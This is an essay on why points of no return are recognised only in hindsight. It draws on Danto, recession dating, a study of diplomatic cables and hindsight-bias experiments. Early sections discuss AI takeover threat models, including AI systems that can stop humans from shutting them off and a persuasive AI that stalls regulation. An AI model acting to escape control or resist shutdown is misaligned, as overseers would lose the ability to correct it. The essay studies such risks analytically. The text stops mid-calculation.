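# Why points of no return are usually identified only in hindsight

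## What a point of no return is

A point of no return is the moment after which no action open to a specified group would prevent a specified outcome. The phrase began in air navigation, where it meant the place on a flight beyond which an aircraft no longer has the fuel to return to the airfield it left. Historians have since applied it to wars and the fall of states, doctors to fatal illnesses, climate scientists to melting ice sheets, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) to the moment when people can no longer keep AI systems under control. A navigator works out the point before take-off, but in these later uses people mostly date it after the outcome has occurred, and they often disagree about the date. Explanations of this delay differ over what kind of fact a point of no return is.

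The borrowed sense is wider than the original one. A pilot who has passed the point of no return cannot get back to the departure airfield but can usually land somewhere ahead. In the wider sense, the unavoidable outcome is a war, a death or a collapse, and retracing one's steps is only one way of escaping it. For example, a man who has swallowed poison cannot undo that, but an antidote may still save him. A point of no return also differs from a turning point, which is a moment when events changed direction, whether or not anyone could still undo the change. An army that crosses a border has certainly changed the direction of events, but its government may still have weeks to call it back.

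### Three dates

A point of no return is the date after which nobody can prevent an outcome. People often confuse it with the date when the outcome becomes visible or the date when they recognize that it was unavoidable. For an asteroid on course for Earth, the point of no return is the last day on which a mission could push it aside, and the outcome becomes visible on the day it strikes. Recognition comes when astronomers establish that the deadline for a mission has passed. That may happen well before the impact if they have tracked the asteroid closely, or after it if somebody has to reconstruct the orbit from the crater.

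*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes the best-known argument for keeping the first two dates apart in the case of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, was writing for people who choose careers by their "AI timelines", their forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. A career that takes many years to have an effect is a poor choice if AI takes over first. Kokotajlo argues that these people should plan around "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", rather than the day AI systems hold firm political control, order people about and monopolize violence. The date that matters for their plans might come years before milestones such as a doubling of world output in four years or the deployment of superhuman general AI.

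Kokotajlo gave three scenarios in which the point of no return comes before AI systems rule anything. In the first, a developer has built a superhuman agent and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it (to make it pursue the goals its makers intend), and rivals will finish and release their own before anyone can persuade them of the danger. An AI takeover might then take years, but the outcome would be settled before it began. In the second, many weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down, while their capabilities advance faster than safety research. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and it has made public debate so tribal that no government or company will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea about existential risk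 in general, that people should pay more attention to when action is still possible than to when the event itself happens.

The people in Kokotajlo's scenarios seem to know that they have passed the point of no return, since they already wish they had started earlier. But a group can pass that point without knowing it and go on making plans for years. The time between an event and the moment when the people it affects learn of it is called the recognition lag. The lag is short for an explosion, but it may be very long for a lost ability, because an ability that nobody tries to use can vanish without any sign.

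### The falling ball

In a comment on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Zack M. Davis objected that Kokotajlo had presented the point of no return as a feature of the world, when it exists only relative to a class of interventions. He gave the example of a 1 kg ball in free fall. Nobody can say when it becomes impossible to stop the ball from hitting the ground until somebody specifies the means of stopping it, so Davis supplied a net of limited strength. He mistakenly rated the net by the force of the falling object, but the force of gravity on the ball hardly changes as it falls. The example works as he intended if the net is rated by momentum, because the ball's momentum, its mass times its speed, grows on the way down.

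A ball of mass m, dropped from rest, has a speed of gt after t seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and air resistance is ignored. Its momentum is then mgt. A net that can stop a momentum p will catch the ball until

t = p/(mg).

Suppose a 1 kg ball is dropped from 100 metres. It lands after about 4.5 seconds with a momentum of roughly 44 kg·m/s. A net that can stop 20 kg·m/s works until about 2.0 seconds after the drop, and one that can stop 40 kg·m/s works until about 4.1 seconds. A net that can stop more than the ball's landing momentum would catch it at any height, so with that net the same fall has no point of no return before impact.

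Suppose the net stays in a shed beside the drop. In one world it is the weaker net and in another the stronger one, and the two look alike. Three seconds after release, both balls are about 56 metres above the ground and falling at the same speed. Nobody fetches the net, so films of the two falls would match frame for frame down to the impact. Yet at three seconds one ball could no longer be saved, while the other could still be saved for another second. The difference between the worlds is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. If somebody had used the net at three seconds, it would have torn in the first world and held in the second.

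No measurement of the ball could settle that. Somebody could test the net with other balls on other days, but the evidence would come from those tests, not from the fall itself. Dating a real point of no return poses much the same problem. The date depends on what would have followed from actions people didn't take, and the record shows only what they did and what happened next.

Davis went further. He expected influence in real settings to be too complicated for any usable point of no return to exist, and thought that if one did exist, it would be a surprising empirical fact that needed explaining. An AI takeover would be a physical event with a definite time, but the date it became unavoidable depends on which counterfactuals one computes, and in his phrase the answer "is not going to fit in a 64-bit timestamp". He added that someone pessimistic about alignment should think most of the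 loss has already happened: some of it when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem, and some in ancient Greece, where nobody discovered natural selection.

Kokotajlo answered that his opening sentence had tied the point to a "we" rather than treating it as an objective feature of the world. The "we" is a group, or even a single person, whose present influence over the future might shrink drastically. He also meant to measure the loss from the influence the group has now, so the point could not lie in the past. Even if the group had far more influence five years ago, the point of no return comes when it loses most of the little it has left.

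Davis is right that a date is meaningless without a net, but that doesn't make the date a matter of opinion. Once someone has specified the ball, the drop and the net, 2.0 seconds is as much a fact as the moment of impact. It is relative in the way a speed is, and speeds are not subjective. Kokotajlo's "we" supplies only part of the specification, since the same people with a better net have a later date. His baseline also keeps the date always in the future, because each time the group asks the question, it measures from whatever influence it still has. That is sensible for someone choosing a career, since influence already lost can't be used, but a historian can't use this baseline to find out whether the date had already passed.

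### What has to be fixed first

To give a point of no return a meaningful date, one has to specify the outcome, the actor, the options available to the actor, and whether prevention must be certain or merely possible.

The date of a point of no return depends on which outcome is meant. "The war" may mean any fighting at all or fighting that spreads to a whole continent, and a government that can no longer prevent a border war may still have months to prevent a general one. The date also depends on the actor, because a single minister may run out of ways to stop a war while five governments acting together still have several. Adding people to the group can move the date later but never earlier.

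The same is true of the option set, the actions counted as open to the group, and it causes most of the trouble. Another participant in the discussion with Davis pointed out that, on the most generous reading of "could", there is hardly ever a point of no return for AI, since somebody always could type in the source code of a friendly superintelligence. Nobody knows what to type, but typing it is physically possible. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith (2011) found the same problem in political theory. If "feasible" means only conceptually or metaphysically possible, then almost every proposal is feasible, including those of anarchists and communists. The option set therefore has to be narrower than everything that is possible, but it is not obvious how much narrower. In 1925, for example, the moulds that make penicillin were already growing, but Alexander Fleming did not notice their effect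 until 1928. A patient dying of a bacterial infection in 1925 was perhaps still curable if the option set includes everything the doctors could physically have done, but not if it includes only what they knew how to do.

The date of a point of no return depends on how certain prevention must be. Let q(t) be the lowest probability of the outcome that any action in the option set could achieve at time t. If prevention must be certain, the point of no return comes when q rises permanently above zero; if prevention need only be possible, it comes when q reaches one. (The theory of viability kernels, which is used to calculate such points in advance, makes a similar distinction.) The two dates can be decades apart, so historians who place the point of no return in different years may simply be using different thresholds. Kokotajlo's wording includes "significantly", which puts the threshold somewhere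 between the two.

### "Could not" and "would not"

An outcome could not have been prevented if every action in the option set would have failed. Saying that it would not have been prevented is a weaker claim, because it means that some action would have worked but the people who could have taken it were never going to. For example, the strong net is ready at three seconds, but the only person near it does not care whether the ball lands.

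Political philosophers discuss this distinction in terms of feasibility. In *Political Feasibility*, Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They then distinguish hard constraints, which nobody can overcome, from soft constraints, which can change. An action that conflicts with a hard constraint is infeasible, while soft constraints make success more or less probable. Other philosophers call an action feasible if the agent would have a reasonable chance of success by trying, so unwillingness alone doesn't make it infeasible. By either standard, a historian who calls a war unavoidable because of the characters of the men in charge has shown only that they would not have avoided it.

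The distinction between being unable and being unwilling to turn back is harder to maintain when the unwillingness looks permanent. In *AI timelines and points of no return*, Gabriel Alfour (2025) describes a Hard point of no return, at which AI systems can prevent humanity from turning them off, and a Soft one, at which people could in theory turn them off but will not, because the systems have become too entangled with the economy, the military and private life. He considers the Soft point roughly as irrecoverable as the Hard one, and likely to come first. A reader questioned whether a lack of political will could count as a point of no return, since political will fluctuates and may come back within a few years. Alfour replied that he meant a condition in which everything is so captive that no independent will to govern remains.

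That reply meets the objection, but only by changing the claim from "would not" to "could not". The claim is now that no body capable of forming the will to turn back still exists, and supporting it requires evidence that the capacity is gone, not merely unused. The objector found it easy to imagine ways back, including an order from the Chinese leadership, an election won by opponents of AI after a collapse in employment, and a military coup, but granted that none was pleasant or sure to work.

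Which of the two phrases fits also depends on the actor. In Kokotajlo's scenario of the lucrative weak systems, governments could slow things down but will not, and the safety researchers cannot make them. So the governments would not prevent the outcome, while the researchers could not. In many disputes over whether a disaster was avoidable, each side is probably thinking of a different group without saying so.

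### When there is no single date

The falling ball has a precise point of no return because the net either holds or tears. People seldom lose influence over a society, an institution or a technology at such a definite moment. Kokotajlo acknowledged that influence might decline over several years, and that the loss might have begun some time ago. Davis objected that Kokotajlo had treated gradual loss as an afterthought, when it was the underlying reality and the "point" was at best an approximation. Another participant suggested reading the point as a toy model, and Kokotajlo was willing to add words to that effect.

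Suppose that, even with the best available action, the chance of disaster was 10 per cent in 2000 and rose by two percentage points a year. It would reach 50 per cent in 2020 and 90 per cent in 2040. Someone who wants better than even odds of prevention will say the point of no return was 2020, while someone who would still act on one chance in ten will say 2040. Further facts about the case can't settle the disagreement, because the two differ only in the bar they set for prevention, which is a choice. The whole curve is therefore more informative than either date.

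The curve can also turn down again. A new drug, a new ally or a change of government may restore options that had seemed lost, and a moment at which the odds were hopeless counts as a point of no return only if they stayed hopeless. Whoever names one is therefore making a claim about every later option too, including those that nobody has thought of yet. That gives a cautious person some reason to wait before naming a date. But it is only one of the reasons on offer for why the naming usually comes so late, and there are broadly five views:

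- Only later events can reveal the point, because nobody can tell beforehand which options have gone for good.
- Hindsight creates the point or misdates it, because people who know how things ended see a necessity that was not there, or put it in the wrong place.
- Underlying conditions settle the outcome early, long before there is anything for those involved to notice.
- Outcomes stay open until late, so that many of the dates people name fall too early.
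- Anyone who knew the options and the dynamics could calculate the point in advance, so that a late date reflects missing knowledge and nothing deeper.

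## The view that only later events can reveal it

Calling a day the point of no return for a war describes that day in terms of later events. People who lived through the day could have recorded every detail and still had no grounds for the description. If that is right, we need no further explanation for why such points are named late, because nobody could have named them sooner, however well informed. The argument comes from the philosophy of history, where the American philosopher Arthur Danto gave its best-known version in the 1960s.

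### Danto's ideal chronicler

Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for sentences that describe one event by referring to a later one. His standard example is "the Thirty Years War began in 1618". Historians usually date the outbreak to the Defenestration of Prague, when Bohemian Protestants threw two of the emperor's governors out of a castle window. The sentence is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618, because nobody knew the fighting would last thirty years. Similarly, the people present at Isaac Newton's birth could not have known that a great physicist had been born.

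To show that poor information is not the reason, Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down at once. The chronicle for 1618 would include who fell from the window, how far, and what everyone in the room intended, but not the sentence about the Thirty Years War. Historians write sentences of that kind constantly, so even a perfect record of events as they happened would not amount to a history of them.

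A recent preprint, *What did Danto show?*, accepts this but denies that it matters much in practice. It distinguishes two reasons why the chronicler falls short. One is that the future was still open. On Danto's view of time, there was no fact in 1618 about whether the defenestration had started a thirty years' war. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the same situation in biology. When a population splits in two, nobody can tell whether a new species has begun, because that depends on what happens to the two groups over many generations.

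The chronicler may also lack a concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching the rocks of Cwm Idwal in north Wales for fossils. They did not notice the traces of the glacier that had carved the valley, although scored rocks and perched boulders lay all around them. Darwin later wrote that a burnt-down house did not show its history more plainly than the valley did. The glacier had long since gone, so they needed a concept rather than a later event to recognize what it had left. Another philosopher of history, Louis Mink, thought that missing concepts limited historical knowledge as severely as missing future events did.

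The argument looks strong when applied to points of no return. "By March the firm could no longer be saved" refers both to a later bankruptcy, say in October, and to every rescue that anyone might have attempted in between. A chronicler who has reached March knows about the accounts, the creditors' letters and the directors' private fears, but not about the bankruptcy or the possible rescues. Some of those rescues may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, as a cure with penicillin did in 1925. Psychologists who study hindsight bias treat hindsight as a source of error, but on this view people can know that the sentence is true only in hindsight. *Danto's Dialectic* similarly interprets Danto as holding that the conditions sceptics regard as barriers to knowledge of the past make that knowledge possible.

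### Enough time on the new course

The sociologist Andrew Abbott made an argument related to Danto's, but about changes of direction, in *On the Concept of Turning Point* (1997), which researchers on careers and life courses still use. According to Legewie and Tucci's *Conceptualizing Turning Points in Socio-economic Trajectories* (2019), Abbott held that people can identify a turning point only in hindsight, once enough time has passed to judge whether a new trajectory has begun. For example, a man who loses his job in May may be back at work in June or may never work again, and the dismissal looks the same at the time in either case.

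The need to wait follows from what Abbott means by a trajectory. O'Carroll and Gray (2010) explain in *A Life History and Mixed Methods approach to examining Turning Points* that he thinks trajectories have inertia, so they absorb a great deal of minor variation without changing their overall direction. A single departure from the usual course is therefore weak evidence of a new course, because stable trajectories also include many departures.

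A rough calculation gives an idea of how long the wait might be. Suppose someone's income ordinarily strays from its usual level by up to w pounds, and then begins to fall by r pounds a year. Nobody can tell the decline from an ordinary bad patch until it exceeds w, which takes

t = w/r years.

If w is £5,000, a decline of £1,000 a year takes five years to stand out, and a decline of £10,000 a year takes six months. So slow changes of direction are the hardest to notice in time, even when they eventually do as much damage.

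Abbott also formally defined a turning point as a maximum or minimum of a mathematical function. This definition depends on later events because a value is a maximum only if the values before and after it are lower, and the later values do not exist yet at the peak. Legewie and Tucci object that an apparent maximum may be part of a cycle, like the crest of a sine wave, in which case the course will turn again by itself. Waiting longer makes this less likely but can't exclude it, so whether "enough time" has passed is always a judgement.

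*Turning points*, an essay from the financial crisis of 2008, argues that people can't know they are at a turning point, because only the larger course of history shows whether a change was lasting or cosmetic. It gives the example of Nguyen van Thieu, who took office in South Vietnam in 1967 amid announcements of a new era, but the old policies and the slide towards defeat continued.

### Dating a recession

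Economists in the United States have turned this kind of waiting into a procedure. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, names the month when the economy peaked before each recession and the month when it reached its lowest point, the trough. The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. "The economy peaked in December 2007" is a narrative sentence, since December 2007 was a peak only because of what happened in 2008.

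The committee announced the December 2007 peak on 1 December 2008, twelve months after it occurred. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008), published a week after the peak month ended, still listed March 2001 as the most recent peak. The evidence remained confusing for much of the year. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) reports that employment peaked in November 2007 according to one survey and in December according to another. Industrial production peaked in January 2008, and sales by manufacturers and traders peaked in June. Gross domestic product rose in the first two quarters of 2008. The committee settled on December 2007 only after determining that the later decline was large enough to count as a recession.

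The committee took four months to identify the February 2020 peak, which came just before the pandemic shut much of the economy. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) explains that the fall in employment and production was deep and widespread enough to count as a recession even if it proved brief. The committee later placed the trough in April 2020, so the recession had already ended when the committee announced that it had begun.

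The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists the lag between each turning point and its announcement since 1980. The committee took four to twelve months to announce the six peaks, about seven on average, and eight to twenty-one months to announce the six troughs, about fifteen on average. In July 1981 it announced that the previous recession had ended in July 1980, and it later dated the peak before the next recession to July 1981, the same month as that announcement.

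The logic of the word "peak" only partly explains these lags. The agencies that publish the figures need time to collect and revise them, and the committee says it waits long enough to avoid any doubt. It has never had to change a date it announced, and presumably it could announce sooner if it were willing to be wrong now and then. Ordinary observers, who did not need certainty, recognized the 2020 recession sooner. In *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession?* (2020), Jeffrey Frankel, a Harvard economist who had sat on the committee in 2008, wrote that everyone already knew about the recession, and even its likely starting date, before the announcement.

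The contrast between 2007 and 2020 fits the calculation with w and r, because a steep fall stands out from ordinary variation almost at once. The committee also eased its usual requirement that a decline last more than a few months. Nobody in June 2020 could be sure that this one would, so the committee let depth and breadth make up for duration. The resulting description depended less on future events, so the committee could apply it earlier.

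### Two million cables

Danto's argument is about what anyone could know in principle. It doesn't show how often people are right when an event seems historic at once, as the fall of the Berlin Wall did. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting History*, tried to measure this using 1,952,029 US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, historians at the department chose 1,723 of these, fewer than one in a thousand, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record of American foreign policy. Risi and colleagues treated that choice as the measure of a cable's historical importance and asked who could have predicted it.

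Risi and colleagues tested two predictors. The diplomats never rated cables for posterity, so the first predictor stood in for their ratings. It was a score built from 22 items of information attached to the cables, such as secrecy markings and labels requesting the attention of the president or secretary of state. Historians who had read hundreds of the cables decided how much each item should count. The second predictor, which stood in for the ideal chronicler, was a machine-learning model that also used the subject labels and the text. It learned from the cables of 1973 to 1978 what sort of document historians select. The team then ran both predictors on the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which historians had selected 168.

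| | Correct picks | False picks | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' ratings | 17 | 753 | 151 | 2.2% | 10.1% |
| Trained model | 27 | 173 | 141 | 13.5% | 16.1% |

Precision is the share of picks that were correct. The diplomats' ratings picked out 770 cables, 17 of them correctly, for a precision of 2.2 per cent. Recall is the share of the selected cables that the predictor found, here 17 out of 168, or 10.1 per cent. Either is easy to improve at the expense of the other. Declaring every cable historic would give perfect recall but a precision of 0.05 per cent. Risi and colleagues therefore set the cut-offs to give the best balance between the two.

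Risi and colleagues described the diplomats' ratings as mixed support for Danto. Eight of the ten cables with the highest scores concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution, and the ratings did well when the researchers mixed selected cables with an equal number of others. But in realistic proportions, more than a thousand ordinary cables surround each important one, so even a small error rate produces many false picks. After testing the model as well, the researchers concluded that Danto was "substantively correct".

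A cable drawn at random from 1979 had about one chance in 1,900 of being a selected one. The chance was one in 45 for a cable picked using the diplomats' ratings, and better than one in eight for a cable picked by the model. Both methods did far better than chance, so contemporaries clearly knew something about what would matter. But nearly all of the picks based on ratings were wrong, and so were most of the model's. Anyone who tries to spot points of no return as they happen will have the same problem if such points are rare among the many crises that look like them.

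The model's mistakes were partly due to the scoring. Of its 173 false picks, 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct ones, and historians had probably chosen one cable to represent several. If all 83 counted as correct, precision would rise to 55 per cent. The model also missed cables that historians had selected. One of the lowest-scoring came from a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The review looked like routine administration at the time, but scholars now see it as an important moment in the history of gay rights. Historians now ask different questions of the same cable, much as geologists came to see signs of past glaciers in Cwm Idwal.

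As a test of Danto, the study has weaknesses that both helped and hindered the model. It was trained on selections that historians made decades later, which nobody had in 1979. But it used only cables and reduced each text to a mixture of 500 topics, so a better reader might well outperform it. The historians' selections also reflect the judgment of a few people, as Emily Erikson, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, pointed out in *Scientific American*'s *Automating History's First Draft* (2019). *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (2017) gives some reason to share her concern. It describes a burst of cables about a 1975 UN debate over who should command foreign troops in South Korea, which historians have largely overlooked and perhaps shouldn't have.

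### Significance and avoidability

Risi and colleagues tested whether people can tell that an event will matter, which is a separate question from whether an outcome can still be prevented. The Defenestration of Prague mattered enormously, but the two sides might still have come to terms afterwards. The last day on which a mission could divert an asteroid may pass without any event that a chronicler would record. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* makes a similar distinction by defining a critical event as one that is both contingent, meaning that people did not expect it, and causally important for the outcome.

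The two kinds of sentence are also true for different reasons. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true because of what happened between then and 1648. "The weak net can no longer stop the ball" is true because of the ball's momentum, the strength of the net and the law of gravity, all of which hold when the sentence is said. The sentence does imply that the ball will land if nothing else can stop it, but any prediction from known laws has implications of that sort. An ideal chronicler who knew some physics and had tested the net could write the sentence two seconds after the drop. The same distinction applies to Dennett's example. It may take generations to learn whether a split founded a new species, but a biologist can often test whether two populations can still interbreed.

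Danto's open future is an especially poor explanation for why points of no return are dated late. Once the outcome is certain whichever available action people take, the future is no longer open in that respect. If they don't know this, they must be ignorant of something that is already true, either about their options or about how events will unfold from here. More investigation can reduce that ignorance, whereas no amount of it in 1618 would have established how long the Thirty Years War would last. The same is true if a point of no return requires only that disaster be, say, 90 per cent likely whatever people do, because that is a claim about present odds and present evidence bears on it.

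Danto shows that anyone who names a point of no return at the time is making a forecast, but not that every such forecast must fail. A well-informed observer in 1618 could have judged a long war likely without knowing that it would last thirty years. In Mink's own example, people may predict that a famine will cause migration, but not how many will leave, when, or where they will go. Whether a forecast can succeed therefore depends largely on how detailed it is, and people who want to prevent a war or a famine seldom need a detailed one.

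Missing concepts are the more serious difficulty. *What did Danto show?* plays this down, arguing that everybody already knows new ideas may overturn present ones, and that this is no reason to stop investigating. That is fair advice for scientists, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to abandon a rescue, because the decision would be a mistake if there were a workable option nobody had thought of. A partial remedy is to consider only what people know how to do at the time, since they can check whether any of that would work, though not whether anything ever will.

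Hindsight also helps less here than the argument supposes. In 1648 historians could write Danto's sentence about the Thirty Years War. But even if the ideal chronicler wrote until the end of time, the chronicle would not include the day the war became unavoidable, because, like the films of the falling ball, it would show only what happened. Later events can refute a declared point of no return if somebody prevents the outcome after all, but they can't confirm one, because there may have been a way out that nobody took. The NBER's committee knows that the American economy peaked in December 2007, but it could not determine from its figures whether the government might still have averted the recession in January 2008.

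## The view that hindsight creates or misdates it

Danto treated knowledge of how things ended as an advantage that historians have over the people they write about. Many psychologists think it is also a handicap. Learning that a firm went bankrupt tends to make people think the bankruptcy was more likely all along, and they seldom notice that the news has changed their view. On this account, people identify points of no return late because knowing the outcome gives them the impression that there was one. There may have been no such point, or they may date it wrongly.

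### One war, four endings

The research began with Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Fischhoff, a psychologist then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave students a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but the ground suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and their troops suffered from heat and cold. The passage ended at the point where all but one of the commanders had met with minor defeats.

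One group of students estimated the probability of each of four endings. The other four groups read the same passage plus a sentence that presented one of the endings as what had happened, so three of these groups believed something false. They too had to estimate the probability of every ending in the light of the passage. In one run, with 20 students in each group, the average estimates were:

| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read this ending |
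|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British did win, but students who believed in one of the other endings also found it more likely than the first group had. Fischhoff ran the test six times, using a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients as well as the war. The supposed ending seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading an ending also multiplied the odds people gave it (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by 1.96 on average, and by more for endings that had seemed unlikely.

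Fischhoff called this tendency creeping determinism, to distinguish it from the conscious philosophical belief that whatever happens has to happen. But only 2.1 per cent of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100 per cent, so nearly all of them still thought things might have gone differently.

The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who also noticed in her study of the attack on Pearl Harbor that a warning signal is obscure before the event and clear afterwards.

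In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students the endings and told them to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened. Their estimates for the supposed ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not known it, so the instruction had very little effect. In a third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students, and those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points too high for it. One of Fischhoff's suggested explanations is that people who know an outcome reason backwards from it, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit never sees the places where others get lost. If he is right, this habit is a problem for anyone looking for a point of no return, because the possibilities they overlook include the ones that might have led to a different outcome.

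### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Psychologists have since divided hindsight bias into three parts. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, call them memory distortion (misremembering one's own forecast), inevitability (thinking nothing else could have happened) and foreseeability (thinking one could have seen the outcome coming).

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) used President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to measure memory distortion. Before each trip, students in Israel estimated the probability of 15 possible events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Fischhoff and Beyth later asked them, unexpectedly, to repeat their original answers. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per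 cent after three to six months. Remembering too low a probability for events that hadn't happened was much less common.

Inevitability is a belief about the world rather than about anyone's forecast. Roese and Vohs attribute it to how people make sense of events: the better the story that leads to an outcome, the more inevitable the outcome seems. In a 1991 version of Fischhoff's experiment, Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie told some readers that an unexpected downpour in the dry season had changed the course of the fighting. Those readers showed no hindsight bias, presumably because the rain could have helped either side.

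Foreseeability is a belief about what someone could have known, so it matters most when people assign blame. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) cites an Italian court that in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed about 300 people. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists.

An event can be inevitable without being foreseeable. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in a survey also called *Hindsight Bias*, cite a study in which people looking back on Leipzig's bid for the Olympic Games regarded the outcome as both inevitable and unforeseeable. Roese and Vohs describe a doctor who sees nothing on an X-ray and is sued after a second X-ray shows a large tumour. The second X-ray may be good evidence that the tumour was already there, and perhaps already beyond treatment, when the first was taken,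 but it doesn't show that the doctor should have seen it.

To name a point of no return is to judge that an outcome had become inevitable, and that judgement can be correct even if nobody could have made it at the time. Memory distortion affects the date through witnesses' accounts. A minister who remembers concluding in May that war was certain may not have thought so until July, and a historian who relies on his memoirs will repeat the mistake.

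### How the finding has held up

*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page by the replication-tracking organization FORRT, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study, of which one succeeded and two failed. In the successful attempt, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people were told to ignore the ending, with 890 people. Knowing the ending moved estimates by an average of 0.6 of a standard deviation (d = 0.60). They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff on how people judge the results of scientific studies. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports an effect of d = 0.40 for that replication, with 608 people.

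Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not. Combining all the comparisons gave d = 0.12. The reported 95 per cent interval, from 0.07 to 0.37, is not centred on that figure, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The other failed replication on FORRT's list, by Pinto (2024), also measured depressive symptoms and has a very similar summary. It may belong to the same project, in which case it is not independent evidence.

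A small sample probably doesn't explain the Brazilian result. Suppose Seda and colleagues divided their participants equally among five groups of about 86, as Fischhoff's design would suggest. A comparison of two such groups would detect a true effect of 0.60 about 97 times in 100, but an effect of 0.12 only about 12 times in 100. The effect in Brazil was therefore probably smaller, and differences in the participants, the translation or the stories could each explain that.

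The stories are especially suspect. In Fischhoff's second experiment, telling people how the Gurkha war had supposedly ended raised the probability they gave that ending by only about one percentage point on average, compared with 8 to 14 points for the other three cases. Fischhoff saw no reason for this except sampling error. If the difference was real, a team that relied on the Gurkha war would have had little chance of reproducing his overall result.

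Fischhoff's survey, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies found the bias in many settings, including medical diagnosis, patent disputes and historical analysis. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might. Roese and Vohs more specifically recommend having people think of other causal explanations for the outcome.

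A recent study of scientists gives less support to the idea that hindsight bias is universal. Many researchers now preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, partly so that they can't later persuade themselves that they expected the results. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results now seemed. The correlation between their answers and whether they had preregistered was −0.01. According to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. They may be right, but the correlation would also be near zero if both groups of presenters were equally biased. The result is clearer evidence that preregistration doesn't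 reduce the bias than that the bias is less general than psychologists thought.

Together, these studies make it reasonable to expect some hindsight bias in judgements about the past, particularly when a good story explains the outcome. They don't provide a standard amount by which to correct those judgements.

### Judging a decision by its result

Knowing the outcome also affects what people think of the decisions that preceded it. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 people to rate a series of medical decisions. In one, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. People rated the decision more highly if the patient survived than if the patient died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases. This is outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. Inflated probability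 estimates can't fully explain it, because the description stated the risk. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same effect.

Doctors make the same mistake when they judge other doctors' care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists the records of 21 cases in which a patient was harmed (*Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, 1991). They wrote a second version of each record, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

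Looking for the last chance to avoid a disaster usually means judging past decisions, so outcome bias can influence which moment people choose. Suppose a general refuses a truce in March and loses the war in June. The refusal looks reckless, and a historian may well call it the point of no return, even if the enemy would have offered the same truce again in April. If the general had won, few people would remember the refusal.

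### How far the bias moves a date

None of these experiments asked when an outcome became unavoidable, but a rough calculation shows what the bias could do to a date. Suppose a historian calls a war unavoidable from the moment its probability reached 90 per cent, which is odds of 9 to 1. In January the odds were even, and they then grew by a fraction g each month. If hindsight multiplies every estimate of the earlier odds by k, they will seem to have reached 9 to 1 too early, by

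s = ln k / ln(1 + g) months.

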